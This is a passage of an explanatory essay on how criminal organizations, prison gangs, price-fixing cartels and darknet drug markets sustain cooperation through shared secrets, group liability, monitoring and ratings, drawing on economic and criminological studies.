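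The bond holds only if the authorities are likely to punish the crime once they hear of it and unlikely to discover it otherwise. Someone who expects the police to catch him anyway loses little when a partner informs. According to Gambetta and Przepiorka, a state with many more laws than it can enforce therefore gives wrongdoers plenty of secrets they can use this way.

Such an exchange is hard to start because nobody wants to confess first, and copies of the evidence may outlast the deal. Recruits often have to give up a secret without getting one in return, which leaves them at the mercy of their recruiters. *Kompromat Can Align Incentives But Ruin Reputations* (Hübert and Little, 2021) models a leader whose subordinate may not report honestly. A threat to release compromising material can improve communication enough to benefit both. But the material may leak by accident, and the organization's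 members may lose standing once outsiders know that it controls people this way.

Written evidence is especially risky. The Brazilian construction company Odebrecht paid $788 million in bribes across 12 countries and recorded them in an encrypted system. *How Is Illegal Activity Organized?* (Henrik, 2025) describes these records as a mutual hostage. Prosecutors later used them as evidence, and 77 executives signed plea bargains.

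Gambetta and Przepiorka tested the exchange of secrets on 186 students in Bologna, apart from everything else that ties criminals together. Two players each decided whether to join a venture. If either stayed out, both received €4.50. If both joined, a coin toss put one of them in charge of the proceeds. He could share them, so that each got €6.50, or take €8.50 and leave his partner with a loss of €1. After eight rounds with changing partners, the experimenters labeled the 94 students who had chosen to cheat at least three times "hawks" and the other 92 "doves". In some later rounds, a player who knew that his partner was a hawk could pay 50 cents to fine him €4, enough to make cheating less profitable than sharing.

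Hawks who could not fine each other mostly cheated. When the computer revealed every label and fines were available, hawks cooperated with each other more, though still less than doves did. When disclosure was voluntary, pairs of hawks who both revealed their labels cooperated about as much as doves. The labels had no such effect without the fines, so loyalty to their own kind does not explain the cooperation. But most hawks hid their labels, and even fewer revealed them when doing so exposed them to a fine. Those who did may have been unusually shrewd or cooperative, so the smaller improvement under automatic disclosure is better evidence that the device itself works.

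### Murder and kinship in two wiretapped groups

Campana and Varese (2013), in *Cooperation in criminal organizations*, looked for similar bonds among real criminals. Italian police had tapped the phones of a Camorra clan near Naples and of a Russian mafia group that had moved from Moscow to Rome. The transcripts contained 1,370 contacts among 51 members of the clan and 295 among 22 members of the Russian group. Campana and Varese treated frequent contact between two members as a sign of cooperation. They noted which pairs had shared information about violent acts, which members of the Russian group had relatives in it, and which members of the clan were related to its boss. They also sorted conversations by task: managing the group, acquiring resources, providing protection or investing money.

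One busy member can appear in dozens of pairs, so a test that treated every pair as independent would overstate the evidence. Campana and Varese therefore reshuffled the members' identities many times and checked how often chance alone produced an equally strong pattern.

Pairs who had shared information about violence were in contact more often, and so were relatives. Shared information about violence had the stronger link with contact in both groups, even though the Camorra clan was built around family. This link also held in work where violence is useless or harmful, such as obtaining clean bank accounts or laundering money in a new territory. Extracts from the study in Washington Monthly's *How Violence Is a Source of Trust* (2013) describe the clan boss's rule that every member of a firing squad had to fire at least one shot, so that each became a hostage to the others. That rule presumably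 caused no extra deaths, but a group that needs new secrets has a reason to commit crimes it would not otherwise need.

Wiretaps record criminals at work, which makes them better evidence than memoirs, but they do not establish causation. Friends confide in each other, and people who often work together have more occasions to mention a murder. Both measures came from the transcripts, so pairs who phoned more often also gave the police more chances to hear them discuss violence. A man may also cooperate with a killer out of fear, rather than because each could report the other. The results for nonviolent work show that these pairs were not in touch merely to plan attacks, but friendship or fear could also lead people to launder money together.

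### Family, clan and habit

Calderoni, Lerner and Bright (2025), in *The dynamics of criminal collaboration*, could test more of the alternatives but did not measure shared violence. They used three police investigations of the 'Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia, each covering 592 to 1,056 people. For every recorded meeting or phone call, their model compared the people who took part with other sets of people who might have.

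Much of the apparent effect of kinship on who met was an effect of belonging to the same clan, a local organization that recruits through families but also has its own bosses and discipline. Sets of people who were all related met at 24 to 49 times the rate of sets with no relatives, depending on the investigation. Once the model included clan membership, the range fell to 4 to 13 times. Members of a single clan met at 19 to 29 times the rate of people who all came from different clans.

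People who had met before were also more likely to meet again, but kinship and clan still made a difference after the model accounted for past contact, so habit can't be the whole explanation. The repeated meetings could reflect routine or trust built up through earlier dealings, and this result doesn't distinguish between the two.

In the 'Ndrangheta data, kinship was not consistently worse at predicting phone calls than meetings once the model accounted for clan. Campana and Varese's result therefore does not seem to come from relatives preferring to talk face to face, which would make kinship look weaker in phone records than it is. Another finding suggests that sharing secrets carries a risk. Two people who had each met the same third person were less likely to meet each other than the model would otherwise predict. Keeping members apart limits how many can testify against one another,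 but it also leaves them with fewer shared secrets to bind them.

Friendship and ethnicity are harder to separate from the other ties. Henrik used a language model to classify how the participants in thousands of illegal deals came to trust each other, and found ongoing relationships in 84 percent of drug-trafficking cases. But this category combines repeated dealings, kinship, friendship and ethnic or clan ties, and Henrik had not yet checked the model's classifications against human coding.

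### A debt that belongs to the gang

In a large prison, people trade drugs and other contraband on credit with strangers, so they cannot rely on family ties and shared secrets alone. David Skarbek (2016) argues in *Covenants without the Sword?* that prisoners develop their own system of rules when the official one is inadequate. The form of that system depends on the size and makeup of the prison population. Prisoners in a small population can punish a cheat by shunning him, but in larger and more varied populations, more centralized organizations such as gangs take over.

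In a prison of 200, a prisoner can learn how everyone else handles their debts, but he can't in a prison of 5,000 with new arrivals every week. Personal reputation therefore has much less force in the larger prison, and it constrains prisoners who will leave soon even less.

A gang lets people rely on one group reputation instead of thousands of personal ones. *Prison Gangs and the Community Responsibility System* (Roth and Skarbek, 2014) applies the term "community responsibility system" to prison society. The term comes from the history of medieval trade, when a creditor could hold a merchant liable for the debts of others from his town. In prison, a creditor takes an unpaid debt to the leaders of the debtor's gang, who can pay it themselves, force the debtor to find the money, or have him beaten.

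Suppose a prisoner owes $200 and will be released next week. He might gain by leaving without paying, but his gang will still be there. If the lender's gang would respond to an unpaid debt by refusing to trade with the borrower's gang, and that trade is worth $5,000 to the borrower's gang, it is better off paying the $200 itself, and better off still making him pay before he leaves. The lender needs to know only which gang the borrower belongs to and whether that gang pays its debts.

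Shared liability also gives a gang reason to police its members. Each new member can run up debts that the others are responsible for, so the gang needs to control who joins and how much they borrow. Written rules help because members move between prisons and need to know what the gang expects of them in each one. The rules also make it easier to tell a legitimate punishment from a personal grudge, which might otherwise split the gang. Nuestra Familia, a Californian prison gang, adopted a written constitution that set out ranks and duties.

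California's prison gangs divide largely along racial lines. The simpler explanation is that prisoners band together out of racial loyalty or hostility, but race can also serve as a label in a system of group liability, because a creditor can see it and a debtor cannot easily change it. Racial hostility is also much older than the gangs, so it cannot by itself explain why they took over as prisons grew. That timing is not conclusive, since the drug trade was growing in the same decades. Prison managers also matter, and Roth and Skarbek's model includes a warden whose choices affect how the gangs organize.

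This system is hard on prisoners who would rather not join a gang. With no group to answer for them, they have trouble getting credit and have nobody to take their side in a dispute, so some join for safety. Members can end up fighting over debts they never owed. A prisoner who cannot pay a debt may also ask relatives outside for money.

A prison gang's power can extend to the street. The Mexican Mafia, another Californian prison gang, uses its great influence over inmates in county jails to extort drug dealers who are still free. The dealers pay because they expect to end up in jail, so their future safety is the hostage. In return, the gang enforces deals between Hispanic street gangs, protects their property and settles their disputes. Federal indictments and other court records support this account. People who live near the dealers have no say in the arrangement, although they may benefit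 if it prevents shootings.

### Doing business without trust

Criminals may need these devices less than the theory suggests. Von Lampe and Johansen (2004), in *Organized Crime and Trust*, examined the illegal alcohol trade in Norway and the black market for cigarettes in Germany. Betrayal was not uncommon, and the victims did not necessarily respond with violence. Von Lampe and Johansen tentatively suggest that criminals can cooperate without trust, and even while they distrust each other. Their evidence is anecdotal, as is much of the evidence for the opposite view.

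The disagreement is partly about what trust means. A supplier who holds a smuggler's brother hostage does not have to think well of the smuggler, and hostages are most useful to people who have no confidence in each other. But some criminals may manage without either trust or hostages. A cigarette wholesaler can accept that one buyer in twenty will never pay and charge all of them about 5 percent more. He can also sell small amounts for cash, so nobody gains much by cheating. These methods suit cheap goods in steady supply better than a large cocaine shipment sold on credit, and they do not help a man who needs his accomplices to keep quiet about a murder.

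## How price-fixing cartels watch and punish their members

No court will enforce a price-fixing agreement, and the executives who make one seldom have murders to confess or brothers to leave as hostages to guarantee their promises. They still have a strong reason to cheat each other. Suppose ten firms agree to charge $100 for a ton of a chemical that costs $60 to make, and each sells ten tons a month for a profit of $400. One firm secretly cuts its price to $95 and doubles its sales, which raises its profit to $700. The other nine each lose a little over one ton, which they could easily mistake for an ordinary bad month. If there were only two firms, the honest one would lose all its sales and know that the other had cheated.

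### Telling a cheat from bad luck

Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, assumed that rival firms would like to collude and asked what stops them. He argued that policing the agreement is a problem of information, because members cannot see each other's secret discounts and have to infer them from where customers go. Carlton and Peltzman (2010), in *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly*, compare this to a game with a die that may be loaded. A player who expects to lose 15 rounds in 50 may not be suspicious if he loses 20, since he would lose that many or more with an honest die about one time in twelve. He would lose at that rate or worse over 100 rounds only about one time in fifty, and over 1,000 rounds practically never.

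A firm with a thousand small customers can detect a rival's discounts much sooner than a firm that depends on a few large orders, because each order won or lost is only one piece of evidence. Stigler pointed out that cheating is easiest for a cartel to detect in a public tender where officials open sealed bids and announce every bidder's price. This procedure protects taxpayers from corrupt officials, but it also lets the cartel see at once which member broke the agreement.

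Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modeled a cartel whose members see the market price but not each other's output. A low price may therefore mean that a firm has oversold or merely that demand was weak. The firms respond with a price war in either case, and later go back to colluding. No firm in the model cheats, because the price wars make cheating unprofitable. Weak demand still sets off price wars, because firms could cheat without being punished if the cartel excused every low price that weak demand might explain.

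A simplified version uses the payoffs from the trade in stolen card numbers. Two firms earn 3 each in a month when both charge the high price. A cheat earns 5 and leaves the other with 0, and a month of price war brings each firm 1. Now add slumps. With probability s, customers stay away and both firms earn 0 whatever they charge, so a firm that earns nothing cannot tell whether its rival cheated. After any such month the two fight for T months and then make peace. If V is the value of being at peace and W the value of being at the start of a war, then

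V = 3(1 − s) + δ[(1 − s)V + sW] and W = (1 − δᵀ)/(1 − δ) + δᵀV.

Cheating brings an extra 2 in a normal month and starts a war that would not otherwise have come, so the firms stay honest as long as δ(V − W) is at least 2. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, the wars have to be this long:

| Chance of a slump in a month | Shortest war that deters cheating | Share of months spent at war |
|---|---|---|
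| 1 in 10 | 2 months | 17% |
| 2 in 10 | 3 months | 38% |
| 3 in 10 | 6 months | 64% |
| 4 in 10 | none is long enough | no agreement |

In the last row, even firms that never cheat would have price wars so often that the periods of high prices would no longer be worth protecting. If the two firms could see each other's sales, they could keep prices high through a slump and start a price war only in response to real cheating. They would then never need a price war, and their customers would lose the months of low prices. Better information therefore raises cartel members' profits, partly at buyers' expense.

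### Score sheets, audits and buy-backs

Lysine is an amino acid that farmers add to animal feed. According to the European Commission, one American, two Japanese and two Korean producers fixed its price worldwide, set sales quotas for Europe and exchanged information to support the quotas. The agreements the Commission found lasted from July 1990 to June 1995, according to Agence Europe's *Fines on members of lysine cartel are reduced*. Unusually, the public can watch this cartel at work, because a cooperating witness helped the FBI record its meetings. In a speech, the Department of Justice (2000) used the tapes to teach business lawyers how international cartels operate. The Department called the cartel's methods "far from extraordinary": the members met under cover of a bogus trade association, kept score sheets of everyone's sales and had a scheme for compensating each other.

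Compensation usually requires a firm that has sold more than its quota to buy from one that has sold less. In the example of the ten chemical firms, a firm makes $35 in profit on a ton sold over quota at $95. If it must then buy a ton from an undersold member at $100, it ends up $5 worse off than if it had kept to its quota, and the other firm recovers its lost sale. The members don't have to start a price war, so customers keep paying the full price. A firm that oversold by accident can also compensate the others without anyone having to decide whether it meant to.

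In *How Do Cartels Operate?*, Harrington (2006) reviewed about 20 European Commission decisions from 2000 to 2004 and found cartels using such buy-backs. He also found that cartels monitored prices but cared more about sales. That makes sense, since a firm can hide a discount in a side letter more easily than it can hide a shipload of goods.

Cartel members report their own sales, so a firm that must pay for overselling has an incentive to underreport. Harrington and Skrzypacz, in *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels*, derived conditions under which firms nevertheless report truthfully and pay each other based on those reports. They found that this arrangement fits the lysine, citric acid and vitamins cartels well. Members of one cartel of that period did not rely on incentives alone and hired an international accounting firm to audit the sales reports.

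The vitamins cartels covered 16 products and 21 manufacturers, with sales of more than $30 billion. Internal memoranda show that Hoffmann-La Roche, the Swiss drug company, set up the citric acid cartel in 1991 because fixing vitamin prices had been so profitable. Archer Daniels Midland then carried the practice from its citric acid division to its lysine business. *Effects of the Vitamins Cartels*, a chapter in a book by the economist John Connor, reports that most vitamin prices took between 12 and 36 months to fall after the formal collusion ended. The three largest producers had stopped meeting but went on secretly exchanging sales data to check that everyone kept to the old market shares. Slow-moving contracts may explain part of the delay, but it still suggests that a cartel can survive for some time without meetings if its members keep sharing sales data.

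Some cartels hired outside firms to keep their records. AC-Treuhand, a Zurich consultancy, served European makers of organic peroxides, which are used in plastics, during an agreement that lasted from 1971 to 1999. It collected the members' sales figures, calculated how far each had strayed from its quota, organized meetings and kept the agreement in its own safe. It also reimbursed travel expenses so that the trips would leave no trace in the members' accounts. AC-Treuhand made no peroxides and did not gain directly from their price, but the European Commission fined it a symbolic €1,000 in 2003. The Commission fined it €348,000 in 2009 for similar work for makers of heat stabilizers, another plastics additive, and the European Union's highest court upheld that decision in 2015. AC-Treuhand's role comes close to third-party enforcement because members could use its figures to decide whom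 to press, although it could not punish anyone itself.

The Sugar Institute, which 14 American refiners ran from the end of 1927 until the Supreme Court ruled against it in 1936, had rules that made discounts visible but did not fix prices or quotas. Refiners had to announce their prices openly and stick to them, and they gave up the special freight, storage and contract terms that let a firm cut its real price without changing its official one. The economists David Genesove and Wallace Mullin studied detailed notes of the institute's weekly meetings and concluded that these rules raised prices. Members used the meetings to interpret the rules, decide whether an unusual deal counted as cheating, and explain in advance anything a rival might misread. Some refiners still cheated, and the others retaliated only mildly.

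Punishment this mild does not fit the price wars in Green and Porter's model, where firms cannot talk to each other. Cartel members who meet every week can ask what happened before they retaliate.

### When the authorities publish the prices

Denmark's 1990 competition act was based on the idea that open prices help buyers. Danish makers of ready-mixed concrete printed list prices but gave each builder a confidential discount, typically a quarter of the list price or more. In October 1993 the Competition Council decided to end the secrecy, hoping that builders would shop around. It collected invoice prices for two grades of concrete from 18 plants in three regions. Roughly every quarter, it published each plant's list price, average price and lowest prices, with a delay of about three months.

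Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) found in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* that the average price of the two grades then rose by 15 to 20 percent in less than a year, while inflation was 1 to 2 percent. Prices rose most sharply around Aarhus, Denmark's second city, where four plants in the sample made nearly all the sales. They increased by 20 to 25 percent there between April and July 1994, just as the firms received the first published figures. Individual plants' prices at first differed from the local average by up to 30 percent, but by the end they were within about 2 to 4 percent of it, and the biggest discounts had disappeared.

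A recovery in building seems unlikely to explain the price increase. Danish construction had reached its low point in the summer of 1993, and concrete output grew by almost 20 percent in 1994, but it was still below its 1991 level. The plants also had plenty of spare capacity. In 1987, when the industry produced over 50 percent more than in 1994, it had used only about 41 percent of its production capacity. Wages and energy prices hardly changed in 1994, and cement became cheaper. The regional pattern also fits the explanation based on information. Prices rose less in Copenhagen, where the council had sampled only half the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where the plants were too far apart to compete much anyway.

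Albaek and colleagues had no comparison regions, and they had no prices from before January 1994 because the council refused to share its earlier data. Their data covered only seven quarters and 18 plants. Prices for the two published grades also rose relative to the average for all Danish concrete. This counts against a general boom as the explanation, but it may mean that firms kept discounting grades whose prices were not published, in which case builders lost less than the published prices suggest. The council stopped publishing prices in December 1996. It conceded that actual prices had moved closer to list prices only because actual prices had risen.

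Even with those gaps, the episode is unusually good evidence of the effect of information alone, since no one has shown that the concrete firms met, promised anything or threatened anyone. The firms could hardly have produced the figures themselves. Albaek and colleagues observe that a firm giving secret discounts has every reason to misreport them to its trade association, and that the authorities would have disapproved of such reports anyway. The figures are believable when an official takes them from the invoices. Albaek and colleagues also cite studies of American railroads, whose rates for carrying grain rose after Congress required the disclosure of contract terms.

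Price transparency can also help buyers. In 2015 Israel required its large supermarket chains to post all their prices online. The economists Itai Ater and Oren Rigbi compared the affected goods with several control groups and found that prices fell by 4 to 5 percent. Discount chains cited price comparisons in their advertising, and journalists published their own. One difference from the Danish case is that a supermarket could always learn a rival's prices by sending someone to read the shelves. The law therefore gave shoppers more new information than it gave the chains, whereas the Danish bulletin revealed discounts that competitors had never been able to see. Overgaard and Møllgaard (2007), in *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly*, describe the economic literature on such exchanges as often conflicting, and these two cases show how findings of harm and of benefit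 to buyers could both be right.

Shared pricing software has made the exchange of information much faster. RealPage, a Texas company, sells landlords a program that recommends rents. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued it, alleging that competing landlords gave the program private data about their leases and vacancies, and that it used the data to advise all of them. If so, the landlords did not need to talk to each other, much as the peroxide makers could leave their calculations to AC-Treuhand. RealPage denied wrongdoing. Under a settlement that the department proposed in November 2025, the company may train its models on competitors' private data only if the data are at least a year old. This delay makes it much harder to notice that a rival has just cut its rents.

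Economists disagree about how much of the software's effect comes from collusion. Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found that buildings using such programs raised rents faster in booms and cut them faster in busts, as a well-informed competitor would. They also found signs of coordination, which they estimated cost tenants about $25 a month per apartment. Lawmakers and judges have tried to separate coordination from competitive pricing. In 2025, a federal appeals court rejected a case against Las Vegas hotels that licensed the same pricing software. The plaintiffs in that case no longer alleged that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data. Since January 1, 2026, California has prohibited using a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade.

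### Cartels too large to police themselves

Score sheets work for five lysine producers, but an industry of several hundred small firms has too many members to watch and too many who would each gain by undercutting the rest. Gambetta and Reuter (1996) argue in *Conspiracy among the many* that mafias find legitimate customers in such industries. Drawing on case studies from Sicily and the United States, they hold that the main service racketeers sell to lawful industries is enforcing agreements about who may serve which customers. In many cases, perhaps most, the owners of the firms under pressure gain the most. Gambetta and Reuter reject the views that the mafia merely frightens off a monopolist's rivals or simply preys on harmless dealers.

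Garbage collection in New York City is their best-documented case. In 1956 the city stopped collecting waste from about 52,000 businesses, which then had to hire private haulers. About 300 hauling firms operated in the 1980s, mostly family businesses, and the largest had fewer than 20 trucks. Each customer "belonged" to one hauler, and no other hauler would serve that customer.

Haulers took their disputes to the grievance committee of a trade association. *Regulating Rackets* (Reuter 1984) describes one such committee, which included a member of the Mafia. He reportedly had no stake in most cases, and the rulings seem to have been fairly objective. Each hauler brought his ledger, and the one who had served the customer first won. After two haulers began forging ledger pages and scuffing them to look old, the committee demanded outside documents such as bills. If the loser could not give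 the customer back, he had to hand over another of equal value or pay cash. *New York City as Organized Crime Fighter* (Jacobs and Hortis 1998) puts the typical payment at 30 to 35 times the customer's monthly bill. One informant told Reuter that in two decades he had never heard of anyone defying a ruling.

Haulers also bought and sold customers openly, and the prices are evidence of how far they trusted each other. In 1979 a court case forced New York Carting to close. Its trucks and other equipment were worth less than $1 million, but the firm sold for more than $10 million. Many of its customers sold for about forty times their monthly bill. The buyers could have waited six months for the firm to lose its license and then approached its customers without paying for them. They paid because they expected every other hauler to respect the purchase. The price of a customer rose from perhaps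 as little as ten months' billings in the late 1950s to as much as fifty by the early 1980s, which Reuter attributes to growing confidence that the agreement would last.

Reuter used the same prices to estimate the harm. He reasoned that in a competitive market the right to serve a customer would sell for at most ten months' billings, so the agreement accounted for at least thirty months' billings of the actual price. The industry billed about $10 million a month, which made the agreement worth $300 million. A normal return of 12 percent on that sum is $36 million a year, or 30 percent of what customers paid. The industry's true revenue was unknown because haulers hid income from the tax authorities, but Reuter thought his estimate was more likely too low than too high.

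Most of that money stayed with the haulers. Racketeers had started the agreement through a corrupt union, but by the time Reuter (1982) examined it in *The value of a bad reputation*, they played only a secondary role as enforcers. *The Rational Racketeer* (Alexander, 1997) found something similar among Chicago pasta makers during the Depression, whose protection payments were much lower than a racketeer with full control of the industry would have demanded. However, some haulers were probably worse off under the agreement, especially those trying to run an honest business. Those who resisted it faced union trouble, burned trucks and, on Long Island, murder.

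The arrangement depended on finding cheats, which was easier because garbage trucks are hard to hide. Criminals cannot always find cheats so easily. Reuter's *The Organization of Illegal Markets* mentions a group of New York bookmakers who tried to fix prices but failed because they could not identify and coerce every other bookmaker their customers could use.

For decades the authorities made the problem worse. The city approved and recorded the sale of customers, which gave the haulers an official register of which hauler owned which customer. It also set a maximum price, which nearly every hauler charged. At $14.70 per cubic yard, it was more than double the price in Boston or Chicago. In 1974 prosecutors indicted 55 firms, but the city let them keep their licenses for a fine of $500 a truck, and the trade association in Brooklyn soon reappeared under a new name. Reuter came to suspect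 that prosecutions helped the cartel, because headlines about mobsters in the garbage business frightened off honest firms that might have entered it.

Events in the 1990s suggest that his pessimism was only partly justified. One hauler went to the authorities after someone burned his truck because he would not give back a customer. A detective then spent three years posing as the hauler's relative and manager. In June 1995 the Manhattan district attorney announced charges against 23 firms, 17 people and four trade associations. A year later a new city commission began refusing licenses to haulers with mob ties. The law that created the commission also let customers cancel their contracts with thirty days' notice, and the commission urged them to get at least four bids. The big national waste companies finally entered the market.

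By 1997 the average price had fallen to $8.70 per cubic yard, 41 percent below the old rate. The World Trade Center's annual bill dropped from $3 million to $600,000. Jacobs and Hortis report total savings of over $330 million a year, about 22 percent of a market then worth $1.5 billion, so the average customer may have saved less than the fall in the rate implies. New York's labor costs, which the haulers' lawyer had blamed for the high prices, cannot have fallen nearly that much so quickly. It is harder to tell which measure lowered prices, because the trials, licensing, canceled contracts and new competitors all came at almost the same time. Unlike the earlier prosecutions, this campaign gave customers and new competitors reason to believe they could safely defy the cartel.

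Competition also drew complaints. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Review of the Department of Sanitation's Commercial Waste Zone Request for Proposals*, the city's sanitation department has since described the trade as hazardous and "overly competitive", with trucks from more than 90 companies crossing the city every night on long, overlapping routes. Any hazard from those trucks also affects outsiders who share the road with them.

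### What cartels cost and how long they last

Connor's *Price-Fixing Overcharges*, a working paper from the mid-2000s, gathered 674 estimates of how far cartels raised prices. The median was 25 percent overall, 18 percent for domestic cartels and 32 percent for international ones. A smaller set of 24 American court verdicts gave a similar figure, about 21 percent. Reuter's estimate for New York garbage is 30 percent of the inflated bill, which equals 43 percent of the competitive price, the base Connor uses. CNN Money's *Talk About Tough Competition* (1996) reported overcharging of more than 40 percent, and the fall in price from $14.70 to $8.70 implies 69 percent.

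A 25 percent overcharge costs buyers more than the cartel gains. Suppose a product costs $100 to make, competitive firms sell 100 units at that price, and a cartel sells 80 at $125. The cartel gains $2,000, all from people who still buy. Another 20 people would have bought at $100 but now go without. If the product was worth anywhere from $100 to $125 to them, they lose about $250 in total, which nobody receives. Most cartels therefore meet the definition of harmful cooperation even if a dollar counts the same for shareholders as for customers. A cartel may not meet it if its product harms third parties.

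Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, found that cartels lasted about five years on average across a range of studies, but many survived for more than ten. Cheating destroyed some, but the greater dangers were new competitors and the need to renegotiate when conditions changed. Cartels with an organization flexible enough to renegotiate were more likely to survive. Schmal (2024), in *Polycentric Governance in Collusive Agreements*, studied 191 cartels from 2012 to 2018 and found that those with several centers of decision-making tended to last longer and receive lower penalties. Good organization may be the cause, or firms may put more effort into organizing cartels they already expect to last.

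Almost all of this evidence comes from discovered cartels, a limitation Harrington (2006) notes about his own findings in *The Anatomy of a Cartel Price Path*. The bias could go either way. Cartels that raised prices sharply are more likely to have aroused suspicion, so the typical overcharge may be smaller than 25 percent. But cartel members who trust each other completely have no reason to confess in return for leniency, so the best-run cartels may be missing from the figures. Agreements that collapsed within weeks are probably missing too, which would make cartels look more durable than they are.

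## What ratings do for sellers on darknet drug markets

Someone who orders cocaine on a darknet market knows the seller only by a nickname, whereas the members of a cartel know who their partners are and where to find them. The buyer may have to pay before the package arrives, and he cannot sue the seller, threaten him or appeal to his relatives. Ratings are one of the few things left that might keep the seller honest.

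### Buying from a nickname

Silk Road, which operated from February 2011 to October 2013, was the first well-known market of this kind. *Online Illegal Cryptomarkets* (2024), a review of the research, describes many later markets whose operators learned from it. In *Traveling the Silk Road*, Christin examined more than 24,400 items on the site, most of them drugs. He estimated sales at about $1.9 million a month, of which the operators kept about $143,000 in commission.

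Eschenbaum and Liebert (2022), in *Dealing with Uncertainty*, explain how such a market works. The buyer reaches it through Tor, a network that makes internet traffic hard to trace by passing it through a chain of relays, and deposits bitcoin in an account on the site. Each listing gives the price, the country of origin, and the seller's rating and past sales. The buyer encrypts his address with the seller's public key so that only the seller can read it. He then pays the seller directly or, if the seller offers it, through the market's escrow service. The seller mails the drugs, and the buyer leaves a rating and perhaps a comment.

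Under these conditions, it is hard to tell from ratings which sellers cheat. *Believe it when you see it* (Norbutas, Ruiter and Corten, 2020) points out that customs may have seized a missing package, and that some buyers falsely report that nothing arrived. Anyone reading a complaint has much the same problem as a cartel member who cannot tell a rival's secret discount from a slump. The buyer has also given the seller his address, which *Does Online Anonymous Market Vendor Reputation Matter?* (Cuevas and Christin, 2024) notes the seller can leak in retaliation. The address is in effect a hostage, and the buyer holds nothing similar from the seller.

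These same conditions make the markets useful to study. Customers cannot find darknet sellers, so the sellers have much less to fear from violence than mafiosi do, and ratings and escrow probably account for more of their honesty.

### The cost of a new name

A good rating can give a seller something to lose by cheating, but an anonymous seller can abandon a bad name and open a new account, which a garbage hauler or a mafioso cannot easily do. Ratings therefore deter cheating only if sellers with new names earn less for some time than those with established ones.

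The game of the thief and the buyer shows how much less. An established seller earns 3 a round by trading honestly and can get 5 once by cheating. If he cheats, he has to start again under a new name and earns d less than 3 in each of the next T rounds, because buyers are wary of newcomers. Suppose also that buyers insist on escrow with newcomers, so that he cannot cheat again until he is established. If δ is his discount factor, honesty pays when

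dδ(1 − δᵀ)/(1 − δ) ≥ 2.

With a discount factor of 0.9, a newcomer must earn 1 less per round for at least three rounds to deter cheating. If he earns only 0.5 less, it takes six rounds, and if he earns 0.25 less, it takes 21. A loss of 0.2 per round is never enough, even if it lasts forever. If buyers treated newcomers exactly like established sellers, d would be zero and even the most accurate ratings would deter nobody. The newcomer's lower earnings work like a bond that every seller, even an honest one, has to post on entering the market.

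As this reasoning predicts, *Order without Law* (Przepiorka, Norbutas and Corten, 2017) found that Silk Road sellers with better rating histories charged higher prices and sold their goods faster than sellers with bad ratings or none. *A reputation for the good stuff*, a thesis from Montana State University, also found that feedback affected prices on Silk Road, by 3 to 11 percent, and that negative feedback mattered most. But a seller with purer drugs would probably earn better ratings and charge more even if buyers ignored the ratings.

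### Sellers who had to start again

The closure of Evolution in March 2015 came closer to an experiment. Its operators shut down what was then the largest darknet market without warning and kept an estimated $34 million of their users' money. Some of its sellers moved to Agora, the other big market, where they had to open new accounts with no ratings. Eschenbaum and Liebert identified these sellers by their encryption keys and followed their prices for cannabis, cocaine and amphetamine. They compared each seller's price for the same drug in the same quantity before and after the move, so lasting differences in the quality of sellers' goods could not explain a change.

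Most of the sellers who moved had been in the top quarter by rating, and many were near the bottom after the move. Their prices fell by up to 9 percent on average relative to other sellers' prices. The price gap was widest after seven to nine weeks and disappeared after 12 or 13, about the time a new seller on Agora needed to build up a high rating. Eschenbaum and Liebert estimate that these sellers lost an average of $4,800 in revenue, or $2,900 if each new review represented one sale.

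They also estimated that a 1 percent better rating raises a seller's price by about 1 percent. A simple comparison of ratings and prices in the same data shows almost no relationship, possibly because buyers who pay more expect more and so give expensive sellers lower ratings. The 1 percent estimate is fairly uncertain. If ratings had no effect on price, chance would still produce an estimate at least that far from zero about 6 percent of the time.

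The timing doesn't quite fit the explanation based on ratings, because the movers' ratings were lowest just after the closure but the price gap kept growing for about two months. Sellers may have been slow to adjust. They may instead have cut prices to win customers in an unfamiliar market, but Eschenbaum and Liebert found no sign that the movers were rapidly regaining market share, which counts against this. Only about a tenth of Evolution's sellers moved to Agora, and they were unusually good ones, so the results are weak evidence of what a mediocre seller would lose.

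A loss of $4,800 may seem a weak deterrent. The movers made roughly 30 sales a week on Agora, and a typical listing was for 7 grams at about $36.50 a gram, or $255, so their weekly sales were worth about $7,800. If drugs cost a seller half of what he charges, he could save $3,900 a week by taking direct payment and shipping nothing. Two weeks of savings would more than cover the cost of starting again.

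However, a cheat would probably lose more than these sellers did. The sellers had kept their encryption keys, so they could prove to old customers who they were. A cheat who wants to escape a bad reputation has to abandon his key, so he loses his regular customers too.

### What regular customers know

Norbutas and colleagues measured how much those customers are worth, using seven months of records from Abraxas, another market active in 2015. For each of 6,441 purchases, they identified the sellers offering a similar amount of the same drug at the time, 28 on average, and examined what distinguished the one the buyer chose.

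On a first purchase, a seller with about three times as many five-star ratings as another had 1.47 times the odds of being chosen. Having the lowest price made no clear difference, although buyers tended to avoid sellers who were generally expensive. On later purchases, a similar increase in five-star ratings from other people multiplied the odds by 1.2, while the same increase in the buyer's own good experiences with a seller multiplied them by 33.5.

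About half of returning buyers' purchases were from someone they had bought from before, but fewer than 1 percent were from a seller they had rated below five stars. Some buyers may have returned to a seller mainly because the seller was the closest, rather than out of trust, and Norbutas and colleagues could not see where buyers lived. But about a quarter of purchases between repeat partners were for a different type of drug, which suggests that buyers trusted the seller as well as liking a particular product.

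Public ratings therefore seem to matter most for a buyer's first purchase from a seller. After that, the buyer can punish a seller who cheats by buying from someone else, as in the repeated game between two people. Bad ratings from other buyers still have some effect, since they made a buyer's own good experience with the seller count for less.

Many disappointed buyers left Abraxas instead of looking for another seller there. Buyers with at least one bad experience were about a third more likely to stop using the market at any given point. If cheated buyers leave, cheating makes the market smaller, although some of them may go back to a dealer on the street. Higher prices for trusted sellers are not enough to show this effect, because they could just mean that ratings move customers from one dealer to another.

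### Which goods need a good name

Ratings should matter most for products that a buyer cannot judge from a photograph. In *The Risk Creates the Reward*, Holtkamp, Duxbury and Haynie (2025) tested this with records from Silk Road 3.1, a later market that reused the Silk Road name. The records covered 10,465 sales between 82 sellers and 4,809 buyers in 2017 and early 2018. They controlled for order size and for lasting differences between sellers.

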